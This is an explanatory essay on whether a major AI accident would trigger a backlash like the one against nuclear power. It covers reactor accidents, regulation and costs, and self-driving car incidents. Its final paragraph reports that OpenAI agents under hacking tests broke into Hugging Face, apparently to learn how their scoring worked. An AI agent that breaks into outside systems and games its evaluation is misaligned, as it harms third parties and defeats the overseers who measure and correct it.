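# Would a major AI accident cause a backlash like the one against nuclear power?

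## What is the warning from nuclear power, and who gives it?

The warning from nuclear power is an argument about artificial intelligence based on the history of nuclear reactors. In the 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated civilian reactors, expected more than 1,000 of them to be running in the United States by 2000. The country has fewer than 100 today. A common explanation is that the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 frightened the public, that governments responded with rules that made reactors too slow and expensive to build, and that Fukushima in 2011 ended a revival.

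Some people warn that a major AI accident could cause a backlash like the one against nuclear power. In a major AI accident, an AI system visibly causes large real-world harm, through malfunction or misuse, but not a global catastrophe. A backlash is a turn in public opinion, politics or investment against a technology, and a useful measure of it is what it stops and for how long. Some of the people who give this warning want governments to leave AI alone, while others want more work on preventing the first disaster.

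### The three accidents

The accident at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979, when pumps in the non-nuclear part of the plant stopped feeding water to the steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, but the control-room instruments suggested that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours while the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, in a partial meltdown. The containment building held nearly all the radioactive material, and what escaped was mostly xenon and krypton gas. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors in the United States, estimates that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about 1 millirem, a fraction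 of the dose from a chest X-ray. Nobody died, and most follow-up studies have found no detectable effect on health. But official statements contradicted one another, the governor advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave, and some 140,000 people fled.

Chernobyl was far worse. On 26 April 1986, the crew of reactor 4, in Soviet Ukraine, was running a safety test at low power and had switched off several protective systems. A design flaw made the reactor's power rise as its cooling water turned to steam, and within seconds the power surged out of control. Explosions tore the building open. The reactor had no Western-style containment, and for about ten days it released radioactive iodine and caesium, which spread over much of Europe. Two workers died within hours, and 28 more plant staff and firefighters died of radiation sickness in the following months. Thousands of people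 who had been children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, though few died of it. Researchers still dispute the long-term death toll. In 2005, a group of UN agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most heavily exposed, and some other estimates are several times higher. About 350,000 people had to move.

At Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, the running reactors shut down properly when a magnitude-9 earthquake struck on 11 March 2011. The tsunami then flooded the backup generators. Without power for cooling, three cores melted over the next few days, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings around them. The accident released roughly a tenth as much radioactive material as Chernobyl. No one died of radiation sickness, though the Japanese government has attributed one worker's later death from lung cancer to radiation. The evacuation did much more damage.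 More than 150,000 people left their homes, and officials have linked over 2,000 deaths to the displacement, many among elderly people.

The backlash against an accident isn't proportional to the harm done. Three Mile Island hurt almost nobody, yet it is the accident Americans blame for the end of their reactor programme. If the analogy holds at all, an AI accident might matter politically without killing many people.

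### The argument in four steps

The warning is easier to test in pieces, because each step can be true while the next one is false.

1. An accident makes people afraid of the technology. Polls can test this, provided that they fall close enough to the accident to rule out a decline that had already started.
2. Fear brings strict rules. The thing to look for is what regulators did afterwards that they weren't already doing. Congress created the NRC in 1974, five years *before* Three Mile Island, largely because critics objected to one agency both promoting reactors and policing them.
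3. The rules stop construction. Utilities also stop building when demand slows or borrowing gets expensive, so this step needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what they would have built without the accident.
4. Society loses the benefits. How much it loses depends on what fills the gap. Per unit of electricity, nuclear power has killed a tiny fraction of the people that coal has, even with Chernobyl in the count, so a coal plant built in place of a reactor is a real loss.

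For AI, "construction" would mean something like training and releasing new models and building the data centres they run on. Rules may not constrain those activities the way they constrain a power station, which stays in one place for decades and needs a licence to operate.

### The warning against regulation

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is probably the best-known person to use this history to argue against AI regulation. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he calls the blocking of civilian nuclear power "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my ..." He blames the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should restrict a possibly dangerous activity until someone shows it to be safe enough, and says it was invented to stop reactors. That is at best too simple, since historians usually trace the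 principle to West German environmental policy of the early 1970s, which was largely concerned with air pollution.

Andreessen extends this argument to AI, which he expects to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." In the manifesto, he even calls those deaths a form of murder. His reasoning depends on the claim that people see the victims of a technology but not the people whom a missing technology would have saved. He developed this claim in a 2023 interview with James Pethokoukis, a pro-market policy writer, using the example of people who die from the smoke of wood fires in their homes because modern energy never reached them.

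Forgone benefits are a real cost of delay, but they favour moving faster only if they exceed the technology's own expected harms. People disagree about whether that is true of AI, and future AI systems have no safety record like the long one that reactors now have.

Andreessen's main historical example is "Project Independence", which he describes in the manifesto as President Richard Nixon's 1973 call to build 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. But he gives the deadline as 1980 in his conversation with Pethokoukis, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism* (2023), and he dates the proposal to 1971 in *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen on the podcast Conversations with Tyler.

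Nixon's televised address of 7 November 1973, which launched Project Independence, contains no such target. It responded to an Arab oil embargo and is mostly about thermostats, speed limits, coal and oil. The project's goal was for the country to be able to meet its own energy needs by 1980. Nixon asked the Atomic Energy Commission to speed up the licensing and construction of reactors so that bringing a plant on line would take six years instead of ten. The Nixon Foundation's summary of the speech gives no number of plants either. Nixon may have used the figure on another occasion, but it most likely came from the Atomic Energy Commission's forecast, which it matches.

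The figure of 1,000 plants was a forecast from an agency whose job included promoting reactors, which makes it a weaker baseline than a presidential plan. Anyone who counts the loss as 1,000 plants minus the plants that exist assumes that utilities would have wanted all of them. In his 1973 speech, Nixon was already complaining about ten-year lead times, more than five years before Three Mile Island. Andreessen is right that Nixon wanted reactors faster and that something was already slowing them down, but the cause wasn't any of the three accidents, which all came later.

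Andreessen also blames the NRC. In the Pethokoukis interview, he calls it another of Nixon's creations and says it "didn't approve a new nuclear power plant for 40 years." Nixon did propose the agency, though Gerald Ford signed the law. The gap in approvals was shorter than 40 years, since the NRC opened in 1975, issued construction permits in its first few years, and approved four new reactors in 2012. The gap was still long, but a regulator can only approve what somebody applies to build, so the gap alone doesn't show who caused it.

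The manifesto never mentions Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. Its account starts at the second step of the chain, with hostile ideas among elites, and doesn't depend on an accident. In the Pethokoukis interview, Andreessen says that software got a "free pass" for forty or fifty years because microchips are too small to frighten anyone, and that critics now direct at computers the fearmongering they once directed at atomic power. By this account, regulators could block AI even if companies ran it perfectly safely.

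In the Cowen interview, Andreessen instead advises governments to regulate uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone, as they did with microchips and databases. A drug designed by an AI system would still need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. This position is coherent and milder than the manifesto's tone suggests, but it is harder to apply to harms that fall outside any already regulated use. If a general-purpose model helps someone make a weapon, for example, that use is already a crime, and the open question is whether anyone should have tested the model first.

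Andreessen has money and influence at stake. His firm invests in AI companies and, according to Semafor's *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind* (March 2026), runs a $1.8 billion fund whose focus areas include AI, energy and defence. He also sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to the introduction to his interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank, in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026). None of this makes the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the history, which the manifesto offers without references. The theme recurs in the interview's summary, which lists regulation among the biggest barriers to progress.

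Pethokoukis, who reports finding no sentence in Andreessen's manifesto to disagree with, adds that some opponents of nuclear power are now calling for a pause on AI. That may well be true of the political coalition, but someone can be wrong about reactors and right about AI. A more careful defence has come up in discussions among the "progress studies" movement (people who study why technical and economic progress speeds up or slows down). On this view, precautions are often warranted, and the only objection is to a bias towards inaction that ignores costs and benefits. Safety rules that pass a cost-benefit test could therefore be acceptable.

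The firm's account of the reactor stall is more moderate than its co-founder's. a16z repeats the claim about 1,000 reactors by 2000 but calls the reasons for the stall "complex" and emphasizes project management, financing and policy. If project management and financing caused much of the stall, the third step of the chain is weaker than the manifesto's argument requires. In *The State of American AI Policy*, a16z partners Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) also discuss why they think policymakers were wrong to equate open-source AI with nuclear risk. The firm can consistently use nuclear power as a lesson about regulators while rejecting it as a guide to how dangerous AI is, but it is then using only half of the analogy.

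### The warning in favour of prevention

The other version of the warning starts with the accident. In March 2025, while President Trump's advisers were drafting a national AI Action Plan, a commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, warned them of "AI's Chernobyl moment". It argues that a single large disaster in cybersecurity, critical infrastructure or biotechnology could destroy public trust and lead to a wave of restrictive regulation. The United States would then lose medical and economic benefits and perhaps its lead over China. On this view, safety work protects progress by preventing such a disaster.

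The commentary gives figures for two of the four steps, the turn in public opinion and the fall in construction, but none for the rules that are supposed to connect them or for the benefits lost. More than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power in the early 1970s, but by 1984 nearly two-thirds opposed it. The commentary cites a statistical analysis that associates Three Mile Island with a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide. According to the commentary, countries were also more than 90 percent less likely to build plants after Chernobyl than before.

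These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Two polls a decade or so apart can't show that opinion changed in 1979. The construction figures are before-and-after comparisons, and other things that discourage utilities from ordering reactors, above all costs, changed over the same years. The commentary also says that Germany shut all 17 of its reactors after Fukushima. That is true, but Fukushima sped up and hardened a decision that began earlier. A previous German government had already legislated a phase-out in 2002, and the last three plants closed only in 2023.

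*Just Security* suggests that the AI equivalent might come from hidden vulnerabilities in AI-written code, which attackers could exploit, or from models that give many more people the know-how for biological weapons. The commentary says that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have themselves cited the biological risk, and it quotes OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. A company can acknowledge this risk without accepting that an accident would halt the industry.

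The commentary's proposals are modest. It recommends that the government keep the staff and expertise of the US AI Safety Institute, which was then facing cuts, and continue testing the most advanced models. It also proposes a central system for reporting AI incidents and an agreed plan for who does what in a crisis. It rejects "heavy-handed" regulation and describes the European Union's rules as overly burdensome. It does not propose reactor-style licensing, which the Chernobyl comparison might lead readers to expect. I suspect the proposals are modest partly because of the audience, since an administration that wanted AI dominance was more likely to listen to an argument about losing it.

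Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, made a similar comparison in 2026 to the *Hindenburg*, the German airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937. Thirty-six people died, and passenger airships never recovered. This kind of backlash works differently because passengers can abandon a technology without a regulator's involvement, so it could hit AI even in a country that passed no new laws. But aeroplanes were about to take over the Atlantic route anyway, which makes it hard to say how much the fire changed. AI has no obvious substitute about to replace it.

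### One history, opposite advice

Both camps believe that excessive rules stopped nuclear power from doing a great deal of good, and that the same could happen to AI. They disagree about where the rules came from. Andreessen blames bad ideas, so he wants to defeat those ideas and keep regulators away from AI. *Just Security* blames preventable accidents, so it argues that the government should build up its capacity to foresee them. Andreessen might see that capacity as the beginnings of another Nuclear Regulatory Commission, while *Just Security* argues that dismantling it raises the risk of a disaster that would lead to one.

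The evidence could therefore weaken either camp's argument, depending on why reactor construction declined. If rules and costs were already holding it back before 1979, preventing accidents wouldn't have saved nuclear power, and the argument that safety protects progress is much weaker, though saving lives is still a good reason to prevent accidents. If accidents caused the decline, Andreessen's advice is risky even by his own standards, because a lightly regulated industry that has one bad accident could end up with the rules it most wanted to avoid. If construction stopped mainly for commercial reasons, nuclear power isn't much of a precedent for either camp.

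Some people reject the shared premise and see strict reactor rules as a reasonable response to a dangerous technology. They ask why AI companies that compare their products to nuclear weapons or warn of catastrophe should face weaker rules. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argues along these lines, and others have proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material and sets advisory safety standards. In their view, a slower build-out can be justified, and the reactor rules weren't necessarily a mistake just because they caused delays.

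## Did accidents stall nuclear power?

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island. They ordered 41 in 1973 but only two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, published a year after the accident. The official count, in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, is 42 orders in 1973, 28 in 1974 and four in 1975. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

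An accident in March 1979 can't explain a collapse in orders that was already clear in 1975. It could still have led utilities to abandon reactors they were building, or prevented orders from recovering.

### Why American orders dried up

By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors they had already ordered (American Nuclear Society, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*). Georgia Power abandoned Vogtle 3 and 4 that year and did not revive them until 2013, with a new design (Power Magazine, *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects*). Of all US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010, 40 percent came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island (Hultman and Koomey 2013, *Three Mile Island*). The share is similar in the official table, which lists 53 of 124 cancellations by the end of 1978.

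Koomey and Hultman's earlier article, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (2011), explains that utilities had also built too much capacity. US electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, fast enough to double in ten years. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3 percent a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than twenty years. But utilities had kept building for the old forecast. They normally aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than peak demand requires, and from 1975 to 1984 they had at least 30 percent more.

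Borrowing was also expensive. Interest rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, which added heavily to the cost of a plant that earns nothing for its first decade. A 1978 law opened electricity generation to independent companies, so investors began to bear the risk of cost overruns that utilities had passed on to their customers. Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident delayed some plants and made them more expensive, but they think these other factors together did more to prevent new orders.

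### The case for blaming Three Mile Island

Sixty percent of the cancellations came after the Three Mile Island accident, and these cost utilities more. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) counts 32 reactors that utilities cancelled during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. A utility may lose hundreds of millions of dollars by abandoning a half-built reactor, but it loses little by cancelling one that is still only planned. Utilities eventually finished 52 of the 94 reactors that were under construction in March 1979.

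This is good evidence that something changed around 1980, but weaker evidence that the accident caused the change, because interest rates peaked in the same years and utilities already had far more capacity than they needed.

Poberejsky and Gex try to isolate the accident's effect using synthetic control. They weight other countries so that the weighted total of those countries' reactors follows the American total as closely as possible up to 1979. They then keep the weights fixed and use the later weighted total to estimate how many reactors the United States would have had without the accident. Their estimate for 2020 is 284 reactors, about 200 more than the actual 96.

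I'd treat 200 as a ceiling, because that number depends on some strong assumptions. The method attributes every later difference between the United States and the comparison countries to the accident, including any effect of the 1978 law. It also assumes that, without the accident, American utilities would have kept pace with countries like France, Japan and the Soviet Union. Poberejsky and Gex exclude Belgium, Spain and Sweden because they cut back too, but leaving out countries that stopped building raises the estimate. The fit before the accident is also poor in places. The synthetic United States has 49 reactors in 1970, when the real one had 78. Most importantly, utilities had ordered just 13 reactors in the four years before the accident, and a realistic counterfactual has to start from that low level of orders.

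The accident did change public opinion. In polls by CBS News and the New York Times, 69 percent of Americans approved of building more nuclear plants in 1977, but only 46 percent did in April 1979. Some of the fall may have come before the accident, since the polls are almost two years apart, but they were taken much closer to it than the polls that *Just Security* cites. Time reported a year after the accident that a majority in a Harris poll still favoured nuclear power, while a similar majority opposed a plant in their own community. Local opposition matters more to a utility looking for a site. Even so, Maine's voters decided in September 1980 not to close their state's only nuclear plant.

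Accidents damaged public trust too. Koomey and Hultman note that the industry had assured people such an accident couldn't happen. Hinderstein (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that after Chernobyl and Fukushima people also associated nuclear accidents with corruption and secrecy.

### Why reactors became so expensive

Fear can also stop construction indirectly, by making regulators demand more than utilities can afford. American reactors did become much more expensive. Overnight cost, the usual measure, excludes interest. In 2010 dollars, it rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some plants completed after Three Mile Island.

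*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) split the cost of one standard Westinghouse design into 61 accounts and calculated each account's share of the total rise between 1976 and 1987. The reactor itself stayed the same, and 72 percent of the rise came from indirect costs, meaning engineering, supervision and administration rather than materials, equipment and direct labour.

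The government database behind the 72 percent figure lists new safety rules, rework, poor planning and low morale as causes, without saying how much each contributed. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the cost of regulation, though people sometimes treat it as one. Brian Potter says in *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (Institute for Progress, 2023) that the same research, by Eash-Gates and colleagues, attributes at least 30 percent of the 1976–88 increase to regulation. But they calculated that 30 percent for the containment building alone, over 1976 to 2017, and it covers only direct interference by safety staff on the building site. The direct cost of the containment building was 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987. Regulation's share of the whole increase could be well above 30 percent or below it.

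Potter's other evidence, which covers the years before Three Mile Island, is better. The number of official guides on acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction, so crews had to tear out finished work. Potter also cites a 1980 study that blamed regulation for a 176 percent increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and mid-1970s. Some of the rules corrected real mistakes. For example, designers had ignored earthquakes until a utility proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault.

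Ted Nordhaus, in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, identifies two jumps in reactor costs. The first followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, in which a federal appeals court made the Atomic Energy Commission take environmental review seriously. Reactors completed under the resulting rules cost about 25 percent more and took over two years longer. The second followed Three Mile Island. For reactors under construction at the time and later finished, median costs were 2.8 times those of earlier plants and construction took 2.2 times as long.

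Those large differences also reflect everything else that slowed construction in the early 1980s, such as utilities dragging out projects they no longer needed. Potter cites a much smaller estimate, that the post-accident safety changes added 10 percent to a new plant's labour costs and 15 percent to its materials costs. The figures may differ because changing a half-built plant costs far more than designing the same feature in from the start. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, lists regulatory stability among the lessons for US policy and suggests that regulators should have to find a substantial hazard before ordering changes during construction.

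Builders of coal and nuclear plants faced the same inflation. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that US states with more pro-environmental politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. This suggests that political opposition raised nuclear costs, although it doesn't show that an accident was necessary.

Pielke argues that the cost increase was a policy choice, since other countries avoided it. France built its standard 900-megawatt reactors in about 65 to 90 months each, and costs rose only modestly within the series. South Korea cut its cost per kilowatt by about half between its first reactor, begun in 1972, and those begun in 1997. In both countries, a single dominant utility built the same design repeatedly.

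Nordhaus thinks standardization gets too much credit. French costs rose with each new class of reactor, and South Korea built nine imported reactors of three different designs before settling on its own. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that US costs rose even among plants of the same standard design, which fits his view that repetition doesn't help much if requirements keep changing. There are also doubts about the Korean figures, which come from the utility and haven't been independently audited.

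France is probably the more reliable comparison, and it suggests that reactors didn't have to become as expensive as they did in the United States. But French costs still rose without a French accident, and American costs were rising fast before the American accident. Andreessen is right that rules did a lot of damage. The accident then made things considerably worse for plants that were still under construction.

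### Chernobyl and the timing problem

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) makes the best-known recent case that an accident stopped nuclear power worldwide. It compares the yearly growth in operating reactors before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident in 34 countries. In the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, growth fell by about 0.7 reactors per country per year. In the other 19, growth barely changed in the simplest comparison, but fell by about 0.3 when the comparison adjusted for income or each country's trend.

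Their graph of US reactors climbs steeply past 1979 and flattens after 1986. In *The Unseen Fallout* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), the economist Alex Tabarrok concludes from these charts that Three Mile Island had very little effect on construction and that Chernobyl ended it.

But a count of operating reactors reflects decisions that utilities made many years earlier. Time gave the average construction time in 1980 as twelve years. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1973 would therefore have finished it around 1985. Since utilities cancelled everything they ordered later, completions would have dried up soon afterwards even if Chernobyl had never happened. The licensing figures from the Energy Information Administration fit this well:

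| Years | US reactors newly licensed for full power |
|---|---|
| 1984–87 | 28 |
| 1988–90 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 2 |

If Chernobyl had discouraged American utilities from ordering reactors in 1986, the gap would have appeared in the late 1990s.

A simple extrapolation by Makarin and colleagues implies that the United States lost 173 nuclear plants because of Chernobyl. Poberejsky and Gex attribute the loss of about 200 reactors to Three Mile Island. The two estimates largely cover the same missing reactors, and both extend a growth trend that reactor orders had already stopped following.

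Chernobyl probably mattered more in Europe. Italy voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and closed its reactors by 1990. In Finland, the share of people with a positive opinion of nuclear energy fell from 35 to 22 percent just after the accident. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023) attributes the slowdown in democracies to longer construction delays, which could affect completions quickly. But Ukraine itself kept its reactors and later extended their working lives (*30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, The Nation), so a country's distance from the disaster doesn't reliably predict its reaction.

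The research also suggests that nuclear power's rivals took advantage of Chernobyl. Makarin and colleagues estimate that fossil-fuel companies increased their US campaign donations by about 40 percent relative to other firms in the election cycle of the accident, though that estimate is statistically weak. After the accident, members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often. In Britain, MPs sponsored by mining unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches, while MPs sponsored by other unions didn't. This doesn't prove that donations changed votes, but a frightening accident would plausibly help a rival industry that already wanted nuclear power to fail.

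The paper also estimates that the world lost 318 million years of life to air pollution from fossil fuels burned in place of the missing plants. It multiplies 0.301 fewer reactors per country per year by 34 countries and 38 years to get 389 missing plants, then credits each with about 816,000 life-years. The paper says the result "should not be interpreted literally", partly because its pollution data begin in 2001. The result also calls for caution because 389 is a count of reactors, while the health benefit is estimated per plant, and many plants have several reactors. A later abstract, in the programme for the American Economic Association's *The Political Economy of Clean Energy Transitions and Climate Policy* (2025), puts the loss at 380 million life-years. Pollution from the coal that replaced nuclear power certainly killed people, but nobody knows how many of those deaths can be attributed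 to Chernobyl.

### Fukushima: one accident, six reactions

After Fukushima, some governments shut reactors that were already running. These shutdowns are better evidence than a fall in new construction that an accident can deprive society of something, because nobody has to guess what utilities would have built.

Japan suspended all 54 of its reactors within about a year of the Fukushima accident, losing roughly 30 percent of its electricity supply. Poberejsky and Gex cite research that attributes about 4,500 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014 to the higher electricity prices that followed. Germany suspended its recent extension of reactor lifetimes within days of the accident and committed within months to closing every reactor by 2022. Makarin and colleagues cite an estimate that the German closures cost society three to eight billion euros a year, largely through air pollution.

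Italy had already closed its reactors, and in June 2011, 94 percent of voters rejected a return to nuclear power. China paused approvals for new plants, but resumed them in 2012 and kept building. By 2025 it was producing 62 percent as much nuclear electricity as the United States, according to Pielke. Britain reviewed its safety rules and went ahead with plans for new reactors. France kept its reactors, but in 2015 it passed a law to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from about 75 percent to 50 percent by 2025.

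Party politics explains much of the difference. Germany's anti-nuclear movement was represented by the Greens, who had already helped to pass one phase-out while in government. Two weeks after Fukushima, they defeated Angela Merkel's party in the state of Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed for decades. The French Greens were weaker, but the Socialists needed them as allies and agreed before the 2012 election to reduce nuclear power. In Britain, both of the largest parties supported new reactors, so protesters had no comparable ally. Opponents in Italy could bypass parliament with a referendum, while those in China could not vote the government out.

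Whether a country had other sources of energy mattered too. Germany had coal and a fast-growing supply of renewable power, while France got three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power and could not have replaced it quickly. But Japan had few fuels of its own and still shut down all its reactors, at great expense, so dependence on nuclear power doesn't guarantee that a country will keep it running. With only six countries to compare, it's easy to find an explanation afterwards that fits them all.

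Several governments have since changed course. Japan had 12 reactors operating again by February 2024 and has restarted more since, including one in January 2026 owned by TEPCO, which also owns Fukushima Daiichi. France dropped its 50 percent target in 2023 and plans at least six new reactors. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and Italy's government has drafted legislation to allow nuclear power again. Germany has not reversed its decision.

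The United States is also trying to build reactors again. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on licences within 18 months and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Public opinion has recovered. Gallup found 61 percent of Americans in favour of nuclear energy in 2025, close to the 62 percent the year before Fukushima. Cost is still the main obstacle. The Vogtle 3 and 4 reactors, which opened in 2023 and 2024, cost about $35 billion together.

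Three Mile Island is part of the revival. Its undamaged Unit 1 went back into service in 1985 and ran until 2019, when its owner, Constellation, closed it because it was losing money. In 2024 Constellation announced it would reopen the reactor, because Microsoft had agreed to buy the electricity for its data centres.

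## What have accidents done to other technologies, and to AI so far?

Gene therapy lost more than a decade after its worst accident, but it recovered. In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, died four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania injected him with a modified virus. Investigators found the researchers had failed to report earlier side effects properly. In January 2000, the Food and Drug Administration halted the gene-therapy trials at their institute. The agency paused more than two dozen other trials in January 2003, after two children in a French trial developed a leukaemia-like disease.

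Investors stayed away from gene therapy for years. China approved a gene therapy in 2003, European regulators approved their first in 2012, and the United States approved its first for an inherited disease in December 2017. The accidents explain only part of the delay. The early viruses used to deliver genes also worked poorly, and researchers needed years to develop safer ones.

Genetically modified crops met a longer backlash in Europe without any comparable accident. The European Union approved no new ones between 1998 and 2004, although nobody had shown that the existing ones had hurt anyone. Mad cow disease had recently badly damaged public trust in food regulators, and campaigners drew on that distrust. European farmers still grow hardly any modified crops, while American farmers plant them on most of their maize and soybean land. A backlash can therefore happen without a disaster,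 which weakens the argument that AI companies can protect their industry by preventing the first one.

### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Self-driving cars are the closest test for AI because they are AI systems that have hurt people on public roads. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the employee who was supposed to watch the road was looking at a phone.

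*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, and Arizona's weak oversight. The NTSB's chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" at a company that hadn't put safety first, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

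Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing even though the company hadn't hidden Herzberg's death, and Uber stopped its tests everywhere else. It restarted on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December and sold the division to a competitor, Aurora, in 2020. But the rest of the industry carried on. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, began charging passengers in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe, less than nine months after the death. The NTSB wanted the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to set requirements for all road testing of automated vehicles. NHTSA only required companies to report their crashes, starting in 2021.

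Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, broke that reporting rule. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car failed to detect her underneath and then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, 2024). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later admitted giving the regulator a false record to influence the investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*).

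General Motors could easily afford $2 million, but Cruise needed permits to run driverless cars in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

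Waymo kept its permits and continued driving in the same city. TechYes (2023) quoted Reilly Brennan, an investor in transport companies, calling the suspension "a line item veto, not a blanket AV policy."

Concealment probably hurt Cruise more than the injury did. The DMV let the company keep operating for three weeks after the crash and acted once it learned that Cruise hadn't shown it footage of the dragging, though Cruise disputed that account. But the DMV also cited the cars' behaviour, and it had made Cruise halve its San Francisco fleet that August after a collision with a fire engine. Uber lost its programme even though it hadn't covered anything up. Both firms were also losing money in a business that was years from profit. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 for that reason alone.

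Waymo has since become by far the largest American robotaxi company. It was giving about 500,000 rides a week in May 2026 (TechYes), and by September it was open to the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo calculates that in 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 82 percent fewer causing any injury.

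Those figures come from Waymo, and Quartz (2026) points out that its cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The figures are also weak evidence about deaths. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have been involved in only about three over that distance. Still, the difference in injuries is too large to dismiss.

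In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the service kept running. This fits the idea that openness protects a company, although the injuries were also much less serious than in the San Francisco accident.

Waymo's worst trouble with regulators came from faults that hurt nobody:

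- **School buses.** Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*).
- **Floods.** After cars drove into flooded areas, Waymo paused all service in four southern cities in May 2026, as SFist (2026) reported.
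- **Roadworks.** Waymo stopped using freeways that same month because of problems in construction zones, and resumed later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV's main complaint was that a problem Waymo had tried to fix had returned. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market. It later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

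Even this order covers only one company on one kind of road, and Waymo's cars still run on ordinary streets. The rules for the whole industry are milder. California now lets police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations and makes companies answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, the NRC changed the requirements for every American reactor.

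### The agent incidents of 2026

Self-driving cars from Uber, Cruise and Waymo could be compared with human drivers, and regulators already knew how to take a car off the road. General-purpose AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, have no such comparison and no regulators with that experience. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part and that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how OpenAI was scoring the test. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", a term for an accident serious enough to alert people to a larger danger without being that danger.

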